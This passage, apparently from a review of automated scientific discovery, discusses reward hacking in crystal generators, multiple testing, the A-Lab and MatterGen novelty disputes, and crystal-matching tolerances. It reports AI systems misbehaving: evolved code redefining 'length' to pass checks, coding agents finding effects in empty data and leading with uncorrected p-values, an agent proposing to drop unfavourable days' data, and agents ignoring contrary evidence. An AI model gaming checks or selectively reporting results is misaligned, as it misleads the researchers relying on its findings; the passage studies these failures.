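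The final reward also lets novelty and uniqueness make up for some instability. Together they earn up to 1 point, while a crystal 0.05 eV per atom above the hull loses only 0.05 points. Training more than tripled the number of mSUN crystals, but the number that were unique, novel and on or below the hull fell from 8 to 7.

A rule that one generator doesn't need may be essential for another. Chemeleon2, another crystal generator trained by reinforcement learning, has no rule against single elements in its reward, and they made up only 9 of its 915 mSUN crystals (about 1%). When Prakash and colleagues used that reward to train their own generator, single elements made up 4.1% to 7.5%. Chemeleon2 rarely produces pure elements whatever the reward, so its developers had little reason to notice the missing rule.

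A longer search can also find exploits that a short one misses. Brenner and colleagues ran their later solar-panel searches for about 200 candidates each. When they raised the limit on panel area from five to twenty times the flat panel's area, the search returned a slightly worse design, even though the earlier design also met the looser limit. A search that misses a better legitimate design could also miss an exploit.

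According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, AlphaEvolve's developers collected common patterns that lead to exploits and gave them to a program that reviewed each experiment before it started. New exploits still appeared often during the runs. In one case, the evolved code defined its own type of list and changed what "length" meant.

A theoretical result gives reason to expect some loophole to remain. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value. It proves that this is almost impossible when a search can choose any random mixture of behaviours. Suppose a generator can make three crystals, X, Y and Z, with true values of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy ranks them correctly, with scores of 0, 1.5 and 2. If the generator makes Z 55% of the time and X 45% of the time,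 its average true value and average score are both 1.1. Making only Y instead raises the average score to 1.5 but lowers the average true value to 1.

In this example, though, the generator with the highest score makes only Z, which is also the best crystal. The theorem shows that some change will raise the score and do harm, but not that a search will end there. The result is also less strict when a search chooses from a finite set of behaviours. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem for that case and shows that, under mild conditions, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true aim. A team adding guards one at a time may still not find it.

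The best theoretical support for convergence is *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, by Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025). Their method is to train a program on a flawed reward, ask people to compare its behaviour with that of a reference program, learn a correction to the reward from their answers, and repeat. They proved that, for a version of this method, the total shortfall from the best possible behaviour grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero.

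The proof covers problems with a limited number of situations and actions, where the true value is a weighted sum of known features. It also requires that people's comparisons reflect the true aim, at least on average. A crystal search rarely meets these conditions. Prakash and colleagues could recognise repacked magnesium at a glance, but nobody can tell by looking which of two compounds on a sparse hull is stable.

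## When does a discovered law or pattern merely fit the data?

Some automated searches score candidate hypotheses, correlations or equations by how well they fit a dataset. Any limited dataset will fit some false hypotheses by chance, so a program that tries enough hypotheses will probably find a few false ones that look convincing.

### The arithmetic of many tests

The usual score for a hypothesis is its p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers often call a result significant if its p-value is 0.05 or less. A program that tests 1,000 false hypotheses at this level will report about 50 of them as significant. With 20 independent tests of false hypotheses, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

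The share of reported findings that are false depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true, as it does in the search for rare stable crystals. If 100 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and the test detects 80% of the true ones but also accepts 5% of the false ones, 36% of the reported findings are false.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.00005 for 1,000 tests. The chance of getting any false alarms is then at most 5%, because the probabilities of a false alarm on each test add up to no more than that. Such a strict threshold also misses many real effects.

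Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a more lenient procedure in 1995. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those reported. The procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the p-value at rank i with 0.05 × i/m, where m is the number of tests. It then finds the last rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold, and accepts that result and every result ranked before it.

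Suppose a search makes ten tests, four of which have p-values above 0.1. The other six are:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

All six results are significant without a correction, two with Bonferroni, and five with Benjamini–Hochberg. The p-value of 0.017 is above its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but that result is still significant because the p-value at rank 5 meets its threshold. If the tests are independent, on average at most 5% of the findings accepted using Benjamini–Hochberg will be false.

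### Tests chosen after a look at the data

Both procedures need a list of tests fixed in advance. Suppose an analyst has data on a useless drug in four age groups, notices that one group shows the largest difference, and tests only that group. The chance that this group has a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, even though the analyst ran only one test. A correction should still count the other three tests, because different data would have led the analyst to run one of them instead.

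Correcting for the number of analyses tried can fail badly when a language-model agent plans and runs them, as Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) show in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They gave agents the data from a well-known 1994 study of minimum wages and employment in fast-food restaurants, and asked for the most statistically compelling finding. One agent, GPT-6.1-Sol, counted 26 analyses and applied Holm's method, a refinement of Bonferroni, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When the team reran the agent on random subsets of the restaurants, it counted between 6 and 194 analyses, and across all the reruns it settled on 129 different ones. A valid list would have to include every analysis the agent might have reported on other data. The list of 26 was too short for that, although correcting for it was enough to make the finding statistically insignificant.

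### How often AI agents find effects that do not exist

In their main experiment, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect. Each trial had 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health six months later. They asked an agent for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let it choose the outcome, the participants and the exact model.

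GPT-6-Luna reported a significant effect in 97 of the 99 trials where its code ran. Three stronger models had lower rates, with 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol, 74% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 54% for Claude Opus 5.5. If the outcomes were independent, testing each one once and reporting the best would give a significant result about 60% of the time. The agents with higher rates had probably also searched through subgroups and statistical models. Luna also reported a significant effect in 97% of 102 datasets built from the data of three published studies, in which the team had replaced the real treatment with a meaningless one.

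The request invited this behaviour, though it also asked the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was. The three stronger models corrected nearly all their significant results for multiple testing somewhere in their reports, but none of the four models returned the corrected p-value as its headline result. Depending on the model, between 31% and 85% of the significant reports opened without giving any concrete reason for doubt.

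The request strongly affects whether an agent searches selectively. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about immigration and asked them whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models to the same survey data and chose one to report. Agents with opposing beliefs tended to reach opposing conclusions, even after the team shuffled the data to remove any real relationship. Another AI model reviewed the reports on this and three other questions for major errors, and 86% passed, so checking the final analysis would usually not have revealed the problem.

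Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this split with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but not with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. Luna is also the model that found effects in nearly every empty dataset, so newer models seem to resist a stated belief much better than a request for a striking result.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested a more neutral request. GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets, 100 times on the real data and 100 times on a copy with every column shuffled. On five datasets it gave a clear yes that it did not give on the shuffled copy. On another five its average answer was no. On the last, about schools in California, it leaned towards yes, but its answers were too similar to those for the shuffled data to be trustworthy. Most of these average answers look reasonable, yet every dataset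 produced a yes in at least one run, so a user who ran the agent only once could have received a yes for any of them. In some runs the agent reported strong relationships in shuffled data, because it misread the statistics or because it tried several tests and relied on the lowest p-value.

Two other studies are more encouraging. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the full logs of two research projects and found that the agents started with marketable claims but dropped them in favour of negative results. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told two agents to look for the defensible analysis that best supported a hypothesis. The instruction hardly changed the agents' regressions, although one agent drew different conclusions from them. But according to *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), an agent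 that helped staff run product trials sometimes suggested removing the readings from unfavourable days.

### Replaying the agent

Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct p-values. They draw many random subsets of the data, rerun the agent on each, and count how often it chooses the same analysis. They then calculate

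corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here a is how often the agent chooses the same analysis again on subsets where that analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and b is how often it does so on the other subsets. By Bayes' rule, the formula gives the chance of a p-value this low when there is no effect and the agent has chosen this analysis. If the agent's choice does not depend on the result, a equals b and the p-value stays the same. In the minimum-wage data, GPT-6-Luna's original p-value was 0.0252. It chose the same analysis on 12.6% of the subsets with a p-value at least that low and on 7.2% of the others, so the corrected p-value is 0.043.

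In the simulated trials with no effect, the replay method reduced Luna's false findings from 98% to about 5%. It required 640 reruns per analysis, and in 19 of the 99 trials the agent never chose its original analysis again. The method also misses real effects. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect 79% of the time, while the replay method, with 240 reruns, detected it 50% of the time.

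### The reusable holdout

A more common safeguard is to withhold some data from the search and test the results on it. The first test on this holdout is reliable. But if the search uses the test result to choose its next hypothesis, it gradually fits the holdout too, as the density-functional search did with its validation set.

Dwork and colleagues (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, used random data to show that accuracy measured on a holdout can be inflated when the same holdout helped select the attributes. They generated 10,000 attributes and a set of unrelated yes-or-no labels. Their simulated analyst chose the attributes that correlated with the labels in both the training data and the holdout, and combined 500 of them to predict the labels. The true accuracy of any such prediction is 50%, but the accuracy measured on the holdout was about 63%.

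One solution is a program that controls access to the holdout. When the search submits a hypothesis, the program compares its results on the training data and on the holdout, adding random noise to the comparison. If the results roughly agree, the program returns the training result, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, it returns the holdout result with noise added.

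Suppose the tolerance is 4 percentage points. If a formula is 71% accurate on the training data and 70% on the holdout, the method reports 71%. If a formula is 80% accurate on the training data and 68% on the holdout, the method reports a figure near 68%, which shows that the formula overfits but reveals very little about why. In the random-data experiment, the accuracy reported by this method stayed close to 50%.

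Researchers can test a great many hypotheses on the same holdout data if they add noise to the results, though the noise means that the holdout has to be fairly large. After a fixed number of results that expose overfitting, they need new data. The holdout can also test a hypothesis only under the conditions in which the data were collected.

### Two laws that fit the same measurements

This limit matters most in symbolic regression, a search for an equation. A program combines variables, constants and operations into formulas, and keeps those that fit the data well without being too long. Very different formulas can fit equally well. Consider two laws for how a force F weakens with distance r:

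F = 1/r²

F = (1 + r/100) × e^(−r/100) / r²

Two different force laws can fit the same measurements. Consider an inverse-square law, like gravity, and a law for a force that almost disappears at distances well beyond 100. Suppose the measurements cover distances from 1 to 10 and each has an error of about 1%. The two laws never differ by more than 0.5% in this range, so both fit. But at a distance of 300, the second force is only a fifth as strong as the first.

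A random holdout from the same measurements would not help, because the laws also agree on those points. Preferring short formulas would select the inverse-square law whether or not it was true. A single measurement at a distance of 300 would distinguish the laws, even with an error of 10%.

AI agents that choose their own experiments can accept a law that merely fits the data. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 31 runs on DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physical laws. The agent designs experiments, observes how objects move, fits possible laws and submits one with an explanation. The benchmark then tests the law on cases the agent has not seen and grades the explanation.

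In one run, the agent submitted a law that reproduced every held-out trajectory to within the noise but attributed the motion to the wrong force. The agent had tested only mild conditions, in which the wrong mechanism and the right one produce the same motion. The held-out cases evidently did not distinguish the two mechanisms either, so the error was found only when the explanation was graded.

In another run, the agent submitted a law that was 3.7σ away from its own observations, where σ is the expected size of the noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a single measurement deviates that far less than once in 4,000 times. Submitting a law despite already having evidence against it may be common. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence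 in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26%.

He and colleagues added two readings after every experiment. One gives the distance, in σ, between the current law and all the data so far. The other lists the range of conditions the agent has tried. The agent has to comment on both in a sentence before it continues. This requirement seems to matter, because when the same readings stood at the top of the instructions, the agent never mentioned them in an entire run.

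The same agent was run twice in a world with three hidden types of particle, once without the readings and once with them. Without the readings, the agent tried 12 laws, and its error was always more than 20 times what noise alone would cause. Its final law predicted motion well enough to pass, but its explanation scored 0.4, below the pass mark of 0.75. With the readings, the agent noticed in the fourth round that its fit was far worse than noise could explain, and decided to test whether the particles differed in how they produce and respond to the force. Its error fell to about twice the noise level, and its explanation received full marks.

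He and colleagues present this as a single worked example, so it does not show how often the readings would help. The improvement came from the reading about fit, so the example does not test whether a list of conditions would have led the other agent out of its tame range.

### Predicting well without finding the mechanism

*EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between prediction and explanation on 26 research problems from fields such as neuroscience, astrophysics and fusion. An agent receives a puzzling observation and a simulator or similar tool, and has four hours to find a mechanism. The benchmark measures how well the mechanism predicts new data, and two AI judges then check whether it is consistent with basic facts of the field. The judges also check how many of 306 questions chosen with experts the mechanism can answer. One such question is why ice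 deforms differently when stretched than when compressed.

| | Predictive accuracy | Questions answered | Problems where the mechanism broke a basic constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Human scientists | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The best agents predicted almost as well as the published human work but explained much less. In one neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the connection strengths between neurons until the output matched a target, then presented the adjusted values as the mechanism. In a fusion problem, Claude Fable 5.1 recognised that a result might be a numerical artefact but did not run the experiment that would have tested this.

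The size of the gap is uncertain. Many of the questions come from the same human research that serves as the comparison, and an agent gets no credit for an insight not on the list. However, expert reviews suggested that the AI judges were sometimes too generous to the agents. The broken constraints are stronger evidence that a model can predict well for the wrong reasons, because they don't depend on which insights the experts asked about.

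### Explaining things that never happened

A convincing explanation is weak evidence too, because people can explain observations that turn out to be false. In 2023, researchers in South Korea reported that a material called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure. Theorists soon proposed plausible mechanisms, but later work showed the claim was wrong. The same thing happened after a 2011 report of neutrinos travelling faster than light.

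Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, proposes a test in which researchers invent a phenomenon that is surprising but not impossible and ask an AI system to explain it. The system could not look up the answer, so a consistent explanation would be evidence of original reasoning. Abram admits that checking the explanation may require a judge at least as capable as the system, and that fluent nonsense could pass the test.

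For an automated search, a more useful measure would be how readily the system accepts a false observation. In a test, the system could be given a mix of real and invented phenomena and asked to explain each one and estimate how likely the observation is to be an error. If it explained both kinds equally well and doubted neither, its explanations would give no information about whether the phenomena exist.

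## Can a laboratory confirm a material that is not new?

Making a predicted material in a laboratory tests the prediction by experiment instead of by another calculation. But someone still has to identify the powder that the furnace produces. If a program does this, it is another evaluator with its own errors.

The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is the most closely examined case. Its developers reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (November 2023) that it had made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. They presented this as evidence that AI-driven platforms are effective for autonomous discovery. Other chemists soon argued that none of the compounds was new. The corrected paper has a different title, counts 36 successes among 57 targets, and no longer claims that the materials were new to science.

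### From powder to verdict

The developers chose crystals from the Materials Project that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main collection of experimentally reported crystals. Every target was on the calculated hull or within 0.01 eV per atom of it. For each target, robots mixed powders, heated them, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern.

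A crystal contains many sets of parallel layers of atoms. X-rays scattered by neighbouring layers reinforce each other at an angle θ that satisfies

2d sin θ = λ

where d is the distance over which the layers repeat and λ is the wavelength. The detector records a peak at each such angle, which chemists report as 2θ. The positions of the peaks depend on the distances, and their heights depend on which atoms the layers contain. A powder has grains in every orientation, so a single scan can record all the peaks, but it reduces a three-dimensional structure to one curve. Different structures can give the same curve.

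According to the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), the A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so the team simulated one from each predicted structure after adjusting the structure's size for known DFT errors. They trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known crystals containing the same elements, and it identified the phases most likely to be in the sample.

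A second program checked the answer by Rietveld refinement. This method starts from a list of phases assumed to be present and calculates the pattern they would produce together. It then adjusts the size of the unit cells, the proportion of each phase and other properties until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. The A-Lab's program had been trained by reinforcement learning to choose which properties to adjust, with closeness of fit as the objective. The refinement was therefore also a search, with the fit as its proxy score.

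The A-Lab kept trying recipes until the target made up more than half of a sample by weight or the recipes ran out, so misidentifying a sample could also end the attempt to make the real compound. If the automated fit was poor, people took over. If they suspected that some elements had swapped places at random, they fitted a version of the target with those elements mixed and still counted the result as a success.

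### Order that X-rays may not show

Many of the targets differed from known compounds only in how their elements were arranged. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, for example, have the same structure and can mix in any proportion. In the mixture, magnesium and nickel are spread at random over the same set of sites, which is called compositional disorder. A standard DFT calculation needs a definite element at every site, so the Materials Project contains only ordered arrangements. One is Mg₃NiO₄, an A-Lab target in which magnesium and nickel follow a regular pattern.

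An ordered arrangement can have the lowest energy and still fail to form in a furnace, because heat favours disorder. If a quarter of the metal sites hold nickel at random, the mixing lowers the free energy per metal atom by

kT × (¼ ln 4 + ¾ ln 4/3) ≈ 0.56 kT

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 0.06 eV per metal atom, or 0.03 eV per atom once the oxygen is included. The ordered form of Mg₃NiO₄ would need an energy advantage larger than that to win at this temperature. Hull energies calculated for zero temperature leave the effect out.

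Diffraction can reveal whether Mg₃NiO₄ is ordered. In the ordered crystal, layers with equal amounts of nickel and magnesium alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. This pattern repeats every 4.203 Å, so X-rays with a wavelength of 1.54 Å should give a peak at

2θ = 2 × arcsin(1.54 / (2 × 4.203)) = 21.1°

At this angle, waves from neighbouring layers are exactly out of step, so they cancel except for a peak produced by the difference between the layers. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a nickel ion has 26 electrons while a magnesium ion has 10, so the difference is large enough to see. In a disordered crystal the layers are the same on average, and the peak disappears.

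Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, found no such peak in the A-Lab's data. The size of the unit cell also matched the familiar mixture. Its edge is 4.214 Å long in magnesium oxide and 4.172 Å in nickel oxide, and it changes almost evenly with composition in between. The A-Lab's value of 4.203 Å therefore corresponds to

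(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 26% nickel

The recipe contained 25%. The sample was very probably a disordered mixture of a kind that chemists had studied for many years.

The same test is almost useless for another target, Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃. Its tin and antimony ions have 46 electrons each, so exchanging them barely changes the pattern. Chemists reported the disordered version in the 1980s, and it is related to Naples yellow, a pigment that goes back to ancient Egypt. Leeman and colleagues fitted the A-Lab's pattern with this known compound and some tin oxide. Their fit does not prove that the tin and antimony are disordered, but when two structures would produce the same pattern, measuring it gives no reason to favor either one. An experiment can test a hypothesis only against alternatives that the researchers consider and the measurement can distinguish.

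Sometimes the evidence lay just outside the measurement. In MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, ordering would add a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°.

### What the critics found

Leeman and colleagues examined 43 compounds, the 41 from the original headline and two that the A-Lab team had made by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. The A-Lab team had classed 36 as full successes and seven as partial ones, in which the target made up less than half the sample. Leeman and colleagues found problems with 35 of the 36 full successes, and many had more than one.

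| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to identify the sample | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, with several peaks unexplained |
| The fitted structure is not the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, predicted as ordered but fitted as disordered |
| Nothing shows that the predicted order is present | 24 | Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ |
| The compound was already on record | 3 | MnAgO₂ |

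The 24 compounds in the third row are the basis for the critics' best-known conclusion, that two thirds of the successes were probably known disordered compounds.

Leeman and colleagues explained all the obvious peaks in the pattern for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ with four known substances. Two were barium compounds that made up 44% and 21% of the sample by weight, and the rest was unreacted starting material. A program that only minimises the overall mismatch can easily accept the wrong answer, because slightly wrong peak shapes across the whole pattern may add as much to the mismatch as one missing peak. The wrong shapes are usually harmless, but a missing peak may mean that the structure is wrong or that another substance is present.

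The critics accepted that three of the predicted materials had probably been made. Other researchers had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023, too late to appear in the 2021 copy of the ICSD that Google DeepMind used in its related prediction work. These three are confirmed predictions, but none is a new material. By this count, the success rate was 3 out of 58, or 5%.

The critique also has limits. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not present their fits as definitive. They fully refined alternative structures for only some of the compounds, and for many others they listed known phases that could explain the pattern. They also point out that a different recipe might still produce the ordered versions. Their evidence that the A-Lab had not demonstrated new materials is therefore stronger than their evidence about what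 each sample contained. Showing that novelty was not demonstrated is enough to defeat a claim of discovery, because the burden of proof is on whoever makes the claim.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided additional data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could refine the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

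Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, more than two years after the paper. They state that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because it had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then refitted the patterns by hand and reclassified four of the 40 as inconclusive, because known phases could also explain the patterns. Reviewers checked the new analysis. A copy of the corrected article on PubMed Central still has the old summary line, with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets.

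In the manual analysis, Szymanski and colleagues compared each target with known alternatives, which answers one of the main objections. They report that for each of the 36 remaining successes, they could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. This means that each sample contained its target but was not necessarily pure, and they say that many samples contained prominent by-products.

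Taken at face value, the automated analysis was right in 36 of 40 cases, or 90%. That figure covers only the successes the program reported, so it does not measure how often the program missed a target that was present. It also depends on what counts as the target. Szymanski and colleagues accept either an ordered or a partially disordered version, because databases of calculated crystals contain only ordered ones. Mg₃NiO₄, which they list among the compounds made with human help, is a success under this rule but a remake of a known mixture under the critics' rule.

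Much of the disagreement over whether there were 36 successes or three is therefore about definitions. Leeman and colleagues reject the broader definition because atomic order can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. This is a good objection if the search chose a crystal for a property calculated from its ordered structure. It matters less if the aim is only to learn which recipes produce a given composition and basic structure.

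The two groups also disagree about which phases are present in the samples with poor fits, and refitting the original X-ray patterns may not settle this. For one contested target, Ba₆Na₂Ta₂V₂O₁₇, Leeman and colleagues cite separate work by Yamamoto and colleagues, who solved the structure and found a different structure type from the one predicted.

### The tantalum–chromium oxide from MatterGen

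A similar dispute followed the publication of MatterGen, Microsoft's crystal generator, in January 2025, even though its developers had taken disorder into account. During peer review, a referee had cited the A-Lab critique and objected to the developers' definition of novelty. According to the paper's *Peer Review File*, they responded by adding 117,700 disordered structures to their reference database and writing a program to recognise when an ordered crystal is a version of a disordered one.

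MatterGen's developers also tried to make four generated compounds and succeeded with one, TaCr₂O₆. MatterGen had produced it when asked for a bulk modulus (resistance to compression) of 200 gigapascals (GPa). The sample had the predicted structure, except that tantalum and chromium atoms were randomly distributed over the same sites. The developers described the compound as novel.

*Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* (Juelsholt, 2026) argues that the compound MatterGen predicted is essentially one first reported in 1971, whose structure researchers solved in 1972. The older compound has equal amounts of tantalum and chromium, while the predicted one has twice as much chromium as tantalum. Both have the same disordered structure, and their unit cells differ by 0.03% in one direction and 0.6% in another. The older compound was in MatterGen's reference database,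 and the training data contained three ordered versions of it. Juelsholt suspects that the software treated similar structures as different partly because the same crystal can be described with different unit cells.

Juelsholt also refitted Microsoft's diffraction data and obtained a different composition, in which tantalum made up 43% of the metal atoms, compared with 33% in the predicted compound and 50% in the previously known one. The new fit was better, with a mismatch score (χ²) of 1.5 instead of 3.6. It gave 10% separate chromium oxide by weight instead of 2%.

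The two analyses differ mainly in how they treat the vibration of atoms. Vibration weakens diffraction peaks, and so does replacing a heavy element with a lighter one, so an error in one estimate distorts the other. In Microsoft's fit the vibration was zero, which is physically impossible. Juelsholt warns that the new composition could also be wrong, because the new fit needed a correction for an instrument whose details were not available. But fixing the vibration well below its best-fit value still gave 41% tantalum. The recipe gives a similar figure. If the starting mixture contained two chromium atoms for every tantalum atom, and a tenth of the product is separate chromium oxide, tantalum must make up about 40% of the metal atoms in the rest.

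Nobody had reported the exact composition TaCr₂O₆, so whether it was new depends on how one counts mixtures. Tantalum and chromium can share this structure over a wide range of proportions, and a search could generate endless "new" compounds within that range. Juelsholt would count one as a significant discovery if nobody had considered that kind of mixture before, or if the exact proportions gave it unusually good properties. The sample meets neither condition, and its measured bulk modulus of 169 GPa is lower than the older compound's 181 GPa.

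Microsoft's team had told referees that the synthesis was only a proof of concept and that they did not claim the material was useful. Those comments predate Juelsholt's paper, and Juelsholt did not contact the team before publishing it. The claim of novelty does not hold up, but the close match with a known compound supports the more modest claim that MatterGen can propose structures close to ones that chemists can make. Juelsholt found no other previously reported compounds among MatterGen's public predictions, apart from some iron-based oxides that Microsoft's team had already identified as probably disordered.

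### Including disorder in the analysis

Several methods let a calculation represent disorder, but each has drawbacks. The simplest replaces the elements that share a site with an imaginary average atom, which is fast but often describes the chemical bonds badly. Another calculates many specific arrangements of the atoms and combines the results. If two elements share 16 sites equally, there are 12,870 possible arrangements before symmetry removes duplicates, compared with 120 if one element occupies only two of the sites. A third method needs less computation because it uses a single arrangement chosen to resemble a random one. As far as Leeman and colleagues knew in 2024, the Materials Project used none of these methods. Juelsholt expects machine learning to reduce the computation required.

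A refinement program could fit the ordered and disordered versions of every target and give extra weight to the peaks that distinguish them. Neutrons can sometimes distinguish elements that X-rays cannot, because neutrons scatter from nuclei instead of electrons. An earlier neutron study detected partial ordering of nickel with zinc and with cobalt in phosphates similar to some of the A-Lab's targets. Measuring the chemical composition also helps, but only if the sample is fairly pure, since a mixture gives an average composition.

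These checks take time, and the A-Lab's main advantage is speed. It now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026). If people have to verify every sample, the lab can confirm new materials only as fast as people can analyse them.

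## How can we tell whether a result is new?

The dispute over MatterGen's tantalum–chromium oxide was partly about what counts as new. Researchers use the word in four senses, and a result can be new in one sense and old in another:

- The model's training data did not contain it.
- A particular database does not contain it.
- Nobody has reported it anywhere, including in papers and patents that no database covers.
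- It differs from earlier results in a way that matters, for example in its structure or its usefulness.

A program can quickly check a result against training data or a database. A literature search takes longer and can never be complete, and judging whether a difference matters usually takes an expert. Crystal benchmarks therefore rely on a database check, but crystals that are already public can pass it. When Betala and colleagues ran samples from existing databases through their benchmark, 21.5% of the crystals from AFLOW, a large public collection, counted as novel because their reference database does not draw on AFLOW. Even among Materials Project crystals that people have already made, 3.7% counted as novel.

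### How a program compares two crystals

The usual tool is StructureMatcher, a program in the free software library pymatgen. *Continuous SUN (Stable, Unique, and Novel) Metric for Generative Modeling* (Negishi, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. It first compares the chemical formulas and reports no match if they differ. Otherwise, it reduces each crystal to its primitive cell, the smallest box that repeats, because many different boxes can represent the same crystal. It then tries different ways of laying one crystal over the other and reports a match if, in any of them, the boxes' edge lengths, the angles between the edges and the positions of the atoms agree within set tolerances.

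The limit on how far an atom may be from its counterpart is

s × ∛(V/N)

where V is the volume of the cell, N is the number of atoms in it and s is a tolerance that the user chooses. In silicon, each atom takes up about 20 cubic ångströms, so the cube root is about 2.7 Å. With the default s of 0.3, an atom can be 0.8 Å out of place and still match. That is a third of the distance between neighbouring atoms.

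Researchers use very different settings. According to *CrystalGRW* (2025), MatterGen's developers used the defaults. *Crystalite* (2026), which describes a later generator, uses looser settings. Martirossyan, Egg and colleagues needed much tighter settings to find duplicates in carbon-24, a standard set of carbon crystals (*All that structure matches does not glitter*, 2025).

| Setting | Edge lengths | Angles | s | Allowed shift in silicon |
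|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for duplicates (Martirossyan and colleagues) | 0.2% | 0.4° | 0.025 | 0.07 Å |
| Default | 20% | 5° | 0.3 | 0.8 Å |
| Loose (*Crystalite*) | 30% | 10° | 0.5 | 1.4 Å |

When matching tolerances are loose, more crystals match a known structure, so fewer count as novel. Loose tolerances also make it easier for a model to get credit for predicting a known structure. Martirossyan and colleagues show a badly distorted crystal that counted as a correct prediction.

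Only 4,250 of the 10,153 structures in the carbon-24 dataset were distinct when compared using tight settings. If copies of one crystal end up in both the training and test data, a model can appear to predict a structure that it was trained on. *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight* (2026) reports a related problem with LuNiSn₄, a compound used as a test target. The dataset already contained a matching crystal, listed under a different description of its symmetry.

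Near the tolerance limit, moving one atom slightly can make a known crystal count as novel. The order of comparison can also change the result. Suppose crystal B matches both A and C, but A and C are too different to match each other. A program that checks each crystal against the earlier ones will count one unique crystal in the order A, B, C and two in the order A, C, B. In practice this hardly affects the totals. When Negishi and colleagues shuffled 10,000 generated crystals several times, the share counted as unique stayed between 99.40% and 99.47%.

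Element swaps matter far more, because StructureMatcher compares formulas first. Replacing all the gallium in a known crystal with aluminium makes it count as novel, even if no atom moves. Negishi and colleagues propose measuring the distance to the nearest known crystal on a scale from 0 to 1, with separate figures for composition and structure. Zinc oxide and gallium nitride, which normally have the same type of structure, are 0.11 apart in structure and 0.88 in composition. Zinc oxide and its own high-pressure form are 0.51 apart in structure and 0 in composition. StructureMatcher returns "no match" for both pairs.

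Researchers still have to choose how much weight to give each part of the combined distance. With the weights that Negishi and colleagues chose, the distance is 0.70 between zinc oxide and gallium nitride but only 0.11 between the two forms of zinc oxide. A researcher looking for new structures would want the opposite ranking.

### New elements in old structures

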